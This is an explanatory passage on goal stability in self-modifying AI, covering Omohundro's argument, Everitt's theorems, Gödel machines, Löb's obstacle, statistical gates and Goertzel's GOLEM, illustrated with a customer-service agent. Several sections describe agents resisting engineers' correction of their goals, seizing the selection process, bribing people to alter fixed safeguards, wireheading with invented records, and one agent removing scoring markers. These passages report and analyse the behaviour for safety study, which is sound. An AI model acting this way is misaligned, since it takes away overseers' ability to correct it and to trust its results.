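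The third theorem is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, u₁, then every policy it later installs will also choose optimal actions by u₁ in the situations the agent actually reaches. In the proof, the agent has acted optimally so far and considers installing a policy that would choose a worse action after some possible observation. Because the agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the current one. An optimal agent therefore won't install it, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

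In 2012, Bill Hibbard proved only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. Even the ignorant agent has such a policy, along with other optimal policies that wreck it. The 2016 result covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent, however the agent chooses between equally good options. Under this result, the agent may still rewrite its code to run faster if its behaviour stays essentially the same.

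*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows the same pattern in a small simulation of an agent that builds cars. One available action changes the agent's reward function without reducing the number of cars it makes. The agent avoids this action whenever the new function would make it choose materially different actions. In several other cases the agent is indifferent to the change. For example, raising the reward for an electric car does not change its decision to build petrol cars as long as the new reward stays below 2. The agent protects the behaviour that its reward function produces rather than the exact numbers in the function.

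### What the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues reasonably call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the paper measures performance by expected u₁-utility, which is also what a realistic agent maximises. The theorem is most useful for identifying the conditions an agent has to meet.

The theorem assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function, which many real systems lack, and that it optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) examines what happens when the agent doesn't optimise perfectly. Perfect optimisation is an odd assumption for component replacement, because an agent that already chooses the best possible action in every situation could only use a new planner to reach the same choices with less computation. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that replace their components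 to get better results. The realistic formula can still describe how such an agent would compare two planners, but there is no longer a proof that the comparison will be correct.

Another condition is that the agent knows what its modifications will do. In the model, an action specifies the new policy or utility function, so the agent never mistakes an edit that changes its goal for a harmless one. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

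Common learning methods break some of these conditions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter give the example of model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from past rewards which actions pay off, without building a model of what its actions cause. Such an agent doesn't evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the value of each action as though the agent will always act optimally afterwards, so it ignores changes to the agent's own policy, much like the ignorant agent. They add that a learned reward function may favour self-modification, in which case the argument fails even for an agent that foresees everything.

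*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. According to the paper, an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. The chess robot hasn't neglected the goal of playing chess while it still has that goal, and once it has given the goal up, neglecting chess is no longer a failure by its own standards.

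The natural reply is that giving up chess is itself an action. When the robot chooses, the year with 1,000 games and the year with 600 are both still in the future, and it can compare them. For someone building an agent, the dispute matters less than how the program chooses. A program that computes expected utility with its present function will reject the change, whether or not rationality demands it. If the program chooses in some other way, a principle of rationality won't make it a realistic agent.

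Even when every condition holds, the theorem shows only that the agent will protect u₁, and u₁ may be a mistake. If the company had accidentally rewarded closed cases instead of solved ones, a realistic agent would resist the engineers' attempts to correct the error. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn what people want. If learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

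The theorem also does not cover tampering with the information that the utility function receives. A realistic chess agent would refuse to replace its function with one that always returns 1, but if its function counts reported wins, it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Omohundro proposes defining utility by what happens in the world instead of by a number in the agent's memory, though the designer must still write such a definition.

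### Replacing a planner

Planner 4 shows what happens when the agent's knowledge is incomplete. It raised the customer-service agent's test score from 78 to 85, but it obstructs customers who want to cancel. The current agent solves 78% of messages of every kind. If 20% of real messages are requests to cancel, planner 4 would lower the overall rate to 68%, because it would solve 85% of the other messages and none of the cancellations (0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68).

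An agent that foresees this values planner 4 at 0.78 + 0.9 × (0.68 × 10) = 6.90. Keeping the present planner is worth 7.8, so the agent rejects the replacement. An agent that relies on the test cases expects planner 4 to solve 0.85 of all messages. It values planner 4 at 0.78 + 0.9 × (0.85 × 10) = 8.43 and installs it.

Both agents apply the realistic formula and judge the replacement by their current goal. The second still ends up working to keep customers subscribed, although nobody edited its utility function. Omohundro's argument gives an agent a reason to reject a change that it recognises as a change of goal, but this does not protect it from a side effect that it failed to predict.

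Current systems seem to be poor at predicting the effects of changes to their own components. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-edits on SWE-bench broke the agent. An agent with a good model of its own workings would have avoided most of those edits. A broken editing tool is also much easier to foresee than a slight change in the outcomes a planner tends to produce.

The view faces a further difficulty when the agent doesn't make the final choice. If the company's selection loop keeps whichever version has the highest score, planner 4 wins by 85 to 78, and the 6.90 that a well-informed agent would assign to it has no effect. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases, since their model covers only changes that an agent makes to its own utility function.

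In most of the self-improving systems described earlier, the agent writes new versions and a fixed program selects among them. A parent with a stable goal and enough foresight could try to write only children that share the goal. But if some children have a different goal and score higher, the program will usually select them more often, so their goal can spread whether or not the parent would approve.

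### Would a capable agent take over the selection?

Defenders of the argument can reply that this division of work is temporary. If an outside process threatens to change an agent's goal, that process is a problem for the agent's present goal, and a sufficiently capable agent will try to solve it. In his talk, Omohundro said that intelligent systems would try to work around any barrier to useful self-modification. An agent that couldn't edit its own code might build a second agent to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that.

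The same reasoning applies to unwanted changes. Omohundro expected agents to store their data in several places, check it for errors, and defend themselves against intrusion and manipulation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* similarly concludes that its formal agent has an incentive to block a physical process that would corrupt the reward function.

By its present goal, the customer-service agent would lose 7.8 − 6.90 = 0.90 if it let the loop install planner 4, so it has a reason to prevent the change if doing so would lose it less than that. It might add cancellation requests to the test cases, or persuade the engineers to do so. A more powerful agent might replace the selection score with its own utility function. The essay *Handicapped Superintelligence* describes a much larger version of this possibility, in which a single agent powerful enough to be in charge of everything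 could steer the evolution of machines in any direction by imposing its own fitness function, the measure that determines which versions succeed.

I think this reply works for an agent that already has a definite goal, understands the selection process, and can change it.

Selection starts much earlier, while the agents are still too weak to notice its effect on them. If a loop has spent fifty rounds favouring planners that keep customers subscribed, the agent that takes control in round 51 will protect that goal. By Omohundro's own reasoning, it will also resist anyone who tries to restore the original goal.

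Another obstacle is that designers have so far mostly kept the selection rules out of the agents' reach. Omohundro predicted that powerful systems would get around such limits, but he offered no experimental evidence.

Taking over the selection also wouldn't improve the agent's foresight. The agent that trusted the 100 test cases would have approved planner 4 even with complete control over the decision. To protect its goal, an agent has to predict how a replacement will behave in untested situations, which is harder when the replacement is more capable than the agent.

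## The view that a replacement should be proved safe first

The customer-service agent that relied on its 100 test cases installed planner 4 because none of those cases involved a cancellation. More cases would help, but customers will always write some messages that nobody has tested. A mathematical proof can cover every possible message, just as a proof about even numbers covers every even number. Some researchers have therefore proposed that a system replace part of itself only after proving that the replacement serves its goal.

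### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works this way. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. A rewrite can replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

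The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine uses without proof. They describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, the resources each computation uses, and the utility function the machine maximises. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code.

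The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, each of which writes a proof line by line. A technique can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the contents of part of the machine's memory, so it can't write an invalid step.

Each technique w has a starting probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 1/2^i, for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. If it needs 100 steps, it finishes in phase 10, by which time the whole search has used at most about 2,000 steps. The search takes longer than the technique alone by a constant factor of roughly 1/P(w), so Schmidhuber calls it optimal in its order of complexity. But the constant can be enormous. With ten possible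 instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has a probability of 1 in 10^20.

The machine switches to new software when it proves a statement of this form:

utility if it switches at time t₁ > utility if it keeps its present software at time t₁

The statement includes a time, t₁, because checking a proof and preparing the switch take time. A checking routine confirms that t₁ has not yet passed and sets a bit of memory from 0 to 1, which no other instruction can do. The routine then waits until t₁ and hands control to the new program.

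The option of keeping the present software includes everything it would do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose the agent finds a planner that solves 80 cases instead of 78, but installing it would use up the time in which the searcher would have found one that solves 90. Waiting then has the higher utility, so the statement that switching now is better is false, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. In Schmidhuber's theorem, every rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that making it is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would produce. The theorem does not guarantee that the new program is the best possible, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

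The Gödel machine evaluates changes with its current utility function, as the realistic agent described earlier does. It may rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change scores better under the current one. The theorem about realistic agents assumed that an agent knows what its modifications will do, whereas the Gödel machine has to prove what they will do.

Some improvements cannot be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and argues that people could not do much about them either. He also points out that some proofs are easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher will save more time over a long life than the change takes, whatever the exact utility turns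 out to be.

A planner is a much harder case because the axioms would have to describe how a language model with billions of weights responds to every possible message, and how customers react to the replies. Nobody can write such axioms, so a Gödel machine would probably reject planner 4 along with every real improvement to the planner. Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, call the Gödel machine the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead of proofs.

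### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Even with perfect axioms, it is hard to prove a new version safe if it also acts on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which they called "tiling" because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust between agents that share the same axioms means being able to prove that whatever a later agent concludes will be true. Löb's theorem prevents the obvious way of doing this.

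Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that, for any statement S:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

T can prove the quoted sentence only when it can already prove S itself. This is surprising, because the sentence claims only that if T proves S, then S is true.

The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Add to T the assumption that S is false. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove S. But if T does not prove S, adding "S is false" to T creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The assumption that S is false must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves S.

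Suppose an agent's goal is that no customer ever pays for something they did not agree to. It takes an action only after proving in system T that the action is safe. Engineers offer it a successor that has the same goal, proof system and rule for acting, but finds proofs faster.

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
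2. The agent cannot check all those actions in advance, because the successor will find proofs that the slower agent has not found.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: for every action the successor might take, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
4. The agent reasons in T, so it has to prove this principle in T.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the principle for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. If T proved it for every action, T would also prove it safe to charge customers who never agreed.
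6. The agent cannot complete the proof that the successor is safe, so it rejects the successor.

When the agent proves that a present action is safe, it can take that action without first proving that its proofs are reliable. The difficulty arises when it reasons about proofs it has not seen, including those its own unchanged code will find later.

Löb's theorem also matters for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has proved a rewrite beneficial. If the rewrite leaves later decisions to a new proof searcher, the machine may need the kind of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. Restricting agents to short proofs does not avoid the problem, because versions of Löb's theorem also hold for reasoners with limited time and memory.

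### Partial ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to have the parent reason in a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can accept a successor that reasons in T. That successor can't accept another one that reasons in T, so the next must reason in a weaker system. Each generation can therefore prove less than its parent, and a chain of 100 replacements needs 100 levels of extra assumptions at the start.

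Another remedy uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which trusts the next. Logicians can construct such sequences so that no generation is noticeably weaker than the one before, but the agents may then postpone acting on their goal forever. Suppose the goal is that a customer eventually gets a refund. The agent proves that its successor will arrange the refund, so it doesn't do so itself. Each successor reasons the same way about the next, and the customer never gets the refund.

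Researchers have also tried giving every generation the same axioms plus a counter of unspecified size, which falls by one each time an agent relies on a successor's proof. This avoids postponement, but it guarantees only that nothing goes wrong before the counter reaches zero.

A more practical arrangement keeps the old proof checker in place. The successor submits a proof for each action, and the checker verifies every line before the action goes ahead. The agent never has to trust a proof it has not seen. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one, so a successor that finds proofs faster is still useful. But every action has to wait for the checker, and this scheme can't be used to replace the checker itself.

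Agents can also give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. It examines several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its present situation.

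These results remove a logical barrier, and they are the most promising of the remedies for agents that act under uncertainty. But an agent can still estimate a successor's value incorrectly. The agent that valued planner 4 at 8.43 was already maximising expected utility, and its mistake had nothing to do with Löb's theorem.

### Proving components one at a time

Most components do not act on proofs, so replacing them does not raise Löb's problem. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine returns the right list without proving anything about the reliability of proofs. The difficulty with ordinary components is the number of proofs needed. The customer-service agent has 81 possible assemblies, so proving something about each one separately would take 81 proofs.

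Contracts reduce the work of proving a replacement safe. A contract adds to a component's interface a guarantee that if the content of the inputs meets certain conditions, the content of the outputs will have certain properties. Engineers prove that each version of a component meets its contract. They then prove once that the contracts together give the property they want.

Suppose the company wants its agent never to change an account unless the customer has confirmed that change. The contracts might include these:

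- The planner, memory and checker can affect accounts only by calling the tool set.
- The tool set changes an account only when it receives a code that matches both the customer and the change.
- The tool set creates such a code only when the customer presses a button to confirm the change.

The joint proof is short. Every account change goes through the tool set, the tool set requires a matching code, and the code exists only if the customer has confirmed the change. With three versions of each of four components, this proof holds for all 81 assemblies, so the engineers need only twelve component proofs and one joint proof. A fourth planner adds 27 assemblies but needs only one new proof.

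The guarantee also holds when components interact. Whatever makes planner 3 and memory 3 work so well together can't cause an unconfirmed account change, because the contract covers every call the tool set might receive.

Xavier Leroy's verified compiler shows that the approach can work on a substantial piece of software. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor through a series of passes, each of which rewrites the program. For most of these passes, Leroy's compiler comes with a proof that the rewritten program behaves as the earlier one did, and these proofs combine into one about the whole translation. The compiler's designers could state precisely what it means for two programs to behave the same way.

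The company has no such statement for its goal. Planner 4 satisfies all the contracts above, since obstructing a cancellation doesn't change the account. An agent that did nothing would also satisfy them.

The engineers could add a contract that requires the planner to call the cancellation tool whenever a customer asks to cancel. But the proof then needs an exact definition of asking to cancel, and "I'm done with this" might be a request or just a complaint. If a language model classifies the messages, the proof covers only those it labels as requests. The engineers can also write such a contract only after someone realises that cancellations are a problem. The goal of solving customers' problems covers many other situations for which nobody has written a contract.

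Contracts are therefore most useful for preventing particular kinds of damage, such as unauthorised payments. They can limit what an agent does after its goal has drifted, even when they cannot rule out the drift.

### Statistical evidence in place of proof

If nobody can prove that a planner is better, a system might still require strong evidence. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Statistical Gödel Machine, a gate that accepts or rejects changes proposed by any other program. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if the evidence passes a threshold. The chance of accepting even one harmful change across all rounds must stay below a total error budget δ.

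In its simplest form, the gate accepts a change when

average gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δₜ) / 2n) > 0

Here n is the number of paired comparisons, a and b are the lowest and highest possible gains in one comparison, and δₜ is the part of the error budget assigned to round t. The subtracted term is a safety margin for chance variation, and it is larger when n or δₜ is smaller.

Planner 4 solved 85 of the 100 test cases and the old planner solved 78, an average gain of 0.07. In a single case, the gain can be −1, 0 or 1, so b − a is 2. With 100 cases and δₜ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.24, which is larger than the gain, so the gate rejects the planner. If the average gain stayed at 0.07, the gate would need roughly 1,220 cases to accept the planner.

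Dividing the budget makes each test stricter. Under one of the schedules in the paper, with ten rounds planned and a total of 0.05, the first round gets 0.017 and the tenth gets 0.0017. Detecting the same gain would then take about 1,660 cases in the first round and 2,600 in the tenth. To conserve the budget, Wu and colleagues first screen each change on a few runs and use the budget only when a promising change goes on to a larger test, called a confirmation.

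The gate can also use a betting rule to collect evidence, which lets it stop early. It starts with a wealth of 1. If it stakes one fifth of its wealth on each comparison, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2 when the comparison favours the new version and by 0.8 when it favours the old one. The gate accepts the change if the wealth reaches 1/δₜ, which is 20 when δₜ is 0.05. If the new version is no better, the bet is at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20.

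### How well the statistical gate works

The original experiments tested changes to the training settings of image classifiers and other learning programs. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, one change looked 2.9 percentage points better after four short training runs. In twelve longer runs it was 4.03 points worse, and the gate rejected it. The gate also rejected all eight changes to a program that balances a pole on a cart, where the existing version already scored close to the maximum. These rejections were correct, but comparing the averages from the longer runs would have led to the same decisions.

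The evidence for correct acceptances is weaker. Wu and colleagues first reported a certified gain of 5.51 points on CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, and later corrected it to about 1.5 points. They also no longer count two other acceptances as certified, because the revised paper's lower bounds for those gains are below zero. With so few runs, the simple rule requires a very large gain. If accuracy could change by anything from −100 to 100 points, 30 paired runs would need an average gain of more than 39 points, even with δₜ = 0.1.

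The revised experiments separate the benefit of a larger test from that of a total budget. In one experiment, a program estimated the areas under 36 curves and could change how finely it divided them. At one level of required accuracy, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one harmful change when the program used only quick screening. When it also confirmed each change on fresh tasks, no run accepted a harmful change, with or without a total budget.

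Another experiment simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each setting. It compared a gate that allowed a 5% error rate in each test with one that allowed 5% across the whole run. The gains are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | 5% for each test | 5% for the whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Largest available gain 0.25** | | |
| Runs with a useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Useful changes accepted per run | 5.36 | 5.03 |
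| Final utility | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| **Largest available gain 0.10** | | |
| Runs with a useless or harmful change | 3.95% | 0.15% |
| Useful changes accepted per run | 1.30 | 0.32 |
| Final utility | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The total budget eliminated few useful changes when large gains were available, but about three quarters of them when the available gains were small. It also prevented little harm, because almost all the changes wrongly accepted under the looser gate had no effect. In these simulations, most of the protection came from confirming changes on fresh data.

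The betting rule causes part of the loss with small gains. When the true gain is 0.10, a stake of one fifth makes the wealth shrink slightly on average, so the gate often fails to accept a real improvement. But a better test would not fully solve the problem. By the tenth confirmation, with at most 512 comparisons, the gate accepts such a change 4.6% of the time, and no test with the same error limit could accept it more than 14.6% of the time.

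Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a gate of this kind will eventually stop accepting changes. These conditions require each test to use a limited amount of evidence and the error allowances to add up to a fixed total. They caution that the proof gives no useful estimate of when this happens and does not apply to every safe learning system.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes the error limit. Its method, TRUST, controls the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, instead of the chance of accepting any. If the limit is 10% and the system accepts 20 changes, about two may be bad. Each acceptance also makes the next test easier to pass, so the tests need not keep getting stricter. A language model uses the history to assign more of the budget to promising changes, but the statistical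 test still determines which changes are accepted.

TRUST also requires more evidence when it reuses test tasks, since a system can adapt to tasks whose results it already has. The guarantee holds only if the designers make this correction large enough.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two base models. On average, 45.59% of the changes accepted by a gate that allowed any higher score were inferior, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the methods compared, at 24.84 percentage points. These results are better evidence than those for the Statistical Gödel Machine that a strict gate can still allow progress.

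Whether a small share of bad changes is tolerable depends on how much damage one can do. Wu and colleagues chose the stricter limit because a single harmful change can lower performance permanently. Their concern seems justified for goal stability, since one change of goal may affect every later decision.

### The formal statement and the intended goal

A proof or a statistical guarantee covers only the statement as written. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the machine's total reward whenever an outside input sets two particular bits of memory to 1. Suppose the company sets those bits whenever a customer clicks "solved". A planner that keeps asking customers until they get tired and click the button might then raise the machine's utility, and the machine could correctly prove this. If the machine also solved the problem of trusting its successors, they would pursue clicks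 too.

Statistical gates have the same limit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot repair a badly specified objective. If the engineers collect 10,000 more cases like the first 100, with no cancellations among them, the gate will accept planner 4 with high statistical confidence, because planner 4 really does perform better on those cases. The gate would reject planner 4 only if the engineers included enough cancellations.

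## The view that a fixed judge can hold the goal steady

A statistical gate judges a new planner by its results on tasks chosen beforehand. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the general-intelligence software project OpenCog, proposed a judge that would score whole predicted futures instead. The system could replace nearly everything around this judge, but not the judge itself. Goertzel sketched the design in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), named after a friend's joke that a self-modifying system needs a traditional Chinese parent who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) presented the design in a journal as the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture.

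He called a system steadfast if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period, which is roughly goal stability. The 2014 definition also counts a system that stops acting as steadfast.

### One replacement, step by step

GOLEM is a fixed arrangement of parts that engineers can wrap around another AI system. The other system supplies the first versions of the replaceable parts, and the arrangement governs how later versions replace them.

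| Part | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it fulfils the goal | Fixed |
| History store | Holds the system's past states and actions, and what it knows of its surroundings | Fixed structure, changing contents |
| Operating program | Chooses the system's actions | Replaceable |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a candidate operating program is to lead to a given future | Replaceable |
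| Searcher | Looks for new programs that do well on a given measure | Replaceable |
| Memory manager | Decides what to store and what to delete | Replaceable |
| Tester | Checks how well a candidate predictor would have forecast the past | Fixed |
| Metaprogram | Uses the searcher to find replacements, and divides computing resources among the searches | Fixed |

The list in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) includes the memory manager, which the 2010 sketch omits. The sketch also places the goal evaluator outside the system.

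The metaprogram picks the operating program with the highest expected goal achievement. For a candidate P, this is

value(P) = p(W₁ given P) × g(W₁) + p(W₂ given P) × g(W₂) + …

where W₁, W₂ and so on are possible futures, the predictor supplies each probability p, and the goal evaluator supplies each score g.

Suppose the company rebuilds its customer-service agent this way. The whole agent, with its planner, memory, tool set and checker, is now the operating program, and it solves 78% of messages. The goal evaluator gives 1 to a future in which the agent solves the customer's problem and 0 to any other. Planner 4, which obstructs cancellations, then goes through these steps:

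1. The metaprogram gives the searcher some computing time, and the searcher produces a candidate agent that contains planner 4.
2. The predictor estimates what this agent would do with real messages. From the history store, it learns that a fifth of them are requests to cancel, so it forecasts that the agent will solve only 68% of all messages.
3. The evaluator's scores and the forecast together give the candidate a value of 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.68.
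4. The metaprogram compares 0.68 with 0.78 and keeps the present agent.

A cruder predictor that did not account for the type of message would have forecast 85%, and the metaprogram would have installed planner 4. The evaluator would still have worked correctly, because it scores only the futures the predictor describes.

The tester is meant to screen out such predictors. Suppose the company once tried a planner that solved 80% of ordinary messages but only 30% of cancellations, for 70% overall. The crude predictor would have forecast 80% for that planner, and the better one 70%. The tester checks both forecasts against the history store and ranks the better predictor higher, so the metaprogram uses that one.

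If the history store contains no such episode, the tester can't distinguish between the two predictors, and the metaprogram may adopt planner 4. Unlike a loop that relied on the 100 test cases, this design can then correct the mistake, because failed cancellations now enter the history store. The predictor that forecast 85% does badly on its next check, a better predictor replaces it, and the metaprogram returns to the old planner. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the successor to the original OpenCog software, likewise presents GOLEM as a design that tests each change first and can roll it back if it doesn't work.

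This ability to correct mistakes is the best argument for a fixed judge, since the system doesn't have to foresee everything. But correction works only if the damage can be undone and the history store records it accurately. For example, if planner 4 marked every customer who gave up as "solved", the crude predictor's forecasts would look excellent.

### What Goertzel conjectured

Goertzel assumed that the goal includes preserving the whole arrangement, so the evaluator gives a low score to any future in which the system has rewritten the metaprogram or the tester. Given that assumption, Goertzel thought one could "very likely prove" that the system would keep its arrangement while seeking to maximise its goal, provided that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the underlying hardware.

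Goertzel did not prove this. He wrote that he had got partway through a proof before other work distracted him, and he called the post a sketch of a vague conjecture. He was also cautious in 2014, when he offered "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may be capable of keeping its goals while radically improving its intelligence.

A proof about GOLEM would have been useful because it would have covered every replacement that went through the fixed parts, and the searcher could have used ordinary trial and error. The Gödel machine needs a new proof for every rewrite, and Goertzel considered it obviously infeasible for practical use.

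Goertzel's two conditions seem too few, however. Suppose the searcher finds an agent that solves 80% of messages but also edits the tester as a side effect. If the predictor misses the edit, the candidate scores 0.80 and the metaprogram installs it. The arrangement has then changed, even though the evaluator worked correctly and nobody touched the hardware. The conjecture therefore needs another condition on how well the predictor can predict tampering. Goertzel partly conceded this in reply to a reader, writing that it was unclear how much one would have to assume about the search methods to get an interesting theorem.

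Another reader thought the first thing to prove was that the system would not "wirehead" itself, or give itself a high score without achieving its goal. Goertzel answered that it could do so only by modifying the arrangement or the evaluator, so a proof that the arrangement persists would rule this out. But an agent can also wirehead by filling the history store with invented successes, which changes which predictor passes the test without changing any fixed part.

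### Who judges the judge?

The argument depends mostly on the first condition, that the evaluator works correctly. Building the evaluator like the rest of the system, with its own searcher, predictor and tester, might help meet this condition by letting it improve too. But it would then need an evaluator of its own, which Goertzel called the grandparent. The series has to end with an evaluator that works on some other principle. He suggested a human, a fixed piece of code, or a method for combining the wishes of many people.

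*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that designers of any self-modifying system must either defer the question of what stays fixed, using an endless series of evaluators, or declare one part fixed. Whatever part carries out a modification must stay unmodified at least while the change takes place. Perrier's example of a fixed part is the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark, which stays the same throughout.

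Perrier also states this in algebra. Let U be the operation that updates a system, and D the operation the system uses to tell one state from another, such as a solved problem from an unsolved one. If the order of the two makes no difference, then UD − DU = 0, and the update hasn't changed the system's ability to tell states apart. Perrier proves that if UD − DU isn't zero, any self-description built from D will normally change under the update too, unless the errors happen to cancel.

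For example, suppose an update changes the evaluator so that it counts every customer who stays subscribed as a success. If the system then uses the new evaluator to check whether it still has its old goal, a customer who failed to cancel counts as a success both before and after the update, and the check finds no drift. Perrier's result is about an abstract model and gives no estimate of how often this would happen. But it shows why an evaluator that the system can rewrite is unreliable for checking whether that evaluator has changed.

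Ending the series with a fixed judge works well if the standard never changes. The proof checker discussed earlier is a good candidate, because the rules for a valid proof will be the same in ten years. A fixed judge is less suited to a goal like "solve the customer's problem". Suppose the company's evaluator counts a case as solved when a person presses a button to confirm it, and customers begin to use software assistants to deal with the company. No person presses the button, so these cases all score 0. The agent now has a reason to neglect them, although the evaluator's rule has not changed.

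In 2010, Goertzel suspected that preserving a formally defined goal was not so hard, given some restrictions on self-modification. He thought the "really hard problem" was making an evaluator that correctly updates the goal as the world changes while keeping the spirit of the original. He added that the spirit of a goal is very subjective.

One answer Goertzel considered was to have the evaluator draw on the combined judgement of a human population, collected and aggregated by computer. People would then adapt the goal as circumstances changed. But a very intelligent system would change what those people want just by dealing with them. He expected such a system to eventually depart from the original human goals and develop in some unpredicted direction. This kind of judge can hold an agent to what people currently want, which the agent can influence, but not to the goal they started with.

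### Goertzel's objections to immutable parts

By 2021, Goertzel was describing two versions of the design, the fixed GOLEM set out above and an adaptive GOLEM in which everything may change with experience. He thought the fixed version would be easier to prove safe, but the adaptive version would learn better. He also found it odd to constrain an advanced system permanently with requirements written by far less advanced ones. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a compromise in which the top-level goals may change, but usually much more slowly than the rest. It states that how goals would evolve in such a system is "not at all well understood". In the same paper, Goertzel offers the intuition that the system would tend towards compassion.

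Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, rejects immutable parts for systems at or above the human level. He gives four reasons, which also apply to guardrails and to AI systems that guard other AI systems:

- A system with some fixed and some highly adaptable parts will often find ways to adjust the adaptable parts so that they work around the fixed ones.
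- Human goals are ambiguous and keep changing, so an exact copy of them is unlikely to be coherent.
- A part that engineers call unchangeable isn't really so if the system can ask, bribe or bargain with people or other AI systems to change it.
- Adding more parties as guardians helps only if the guardians have suitable motives.

He calls this his "strong feeling" and supports it with general reasons, without a proof or an experiment. Instead of fixed parts, he proposes metagoals, which are goals about how a system should manage its own goals. He accepts that these won't give absolute guarantees.

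These objections dispute whether the conjecture's conditions can be met, rather than refuting the conjecture itself. The objection about ambiguous goals is that an evaluator couldn't do its job correctly for long, which Goertzel had already named as the hard problem in 2010. The objection about bribery is that the fixed parts won't stay untouched. One reply is that an agent will bribe the engineers only if its operating program leads it to, and the metaprogram would refuse to install such a program if the predictor foresaw the bribe. GOLEM is meant to keep that sort of system from taking over. But this reply depends on how good the predictor is, and it doesn't cover engineers who change the evaluator for their own reasons, such as a deadline.

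The point about workarounds is the most damaging, because it applies even when both of Goertzel's conditions hold. Suppose the history store is filling up, and cancellations involve long conversations. A new memory manager deletes these conversations to save space, which makes the system faster. The tester now checks predictors against a history in which nobody cancels. The crude predictor does as well as the better one, perhaps slightly better because it is simpler, and the metaprogram approves planner 4 based on the crude predictor's forecast. This happens even though every fixed part works as designed and nothing in the system is trying to evade them.

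Weak systems already do something similar. For example, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the scoring code's markers. This is a single case, but the agent was well below the human level of ability that Goertzel had in mind.

His objections therefore rule out the fixed GOLEM as a guarantee for very capable systems, which is what he had wanted it for. They are weaker against a more modest use. Engineers who keep an evaluator and full records where the agent can't reach them will still catch some bad replacements and can undo them. In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel himself keeps a check on deliberate self-modifications, because a single large change could otherwise wreck a goal. He argues that the check alone is not enough, because a goal can also wear away through forgetting, data corruption or quiet tampering, which are never submitted for approval.

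### Drexler's separate development process

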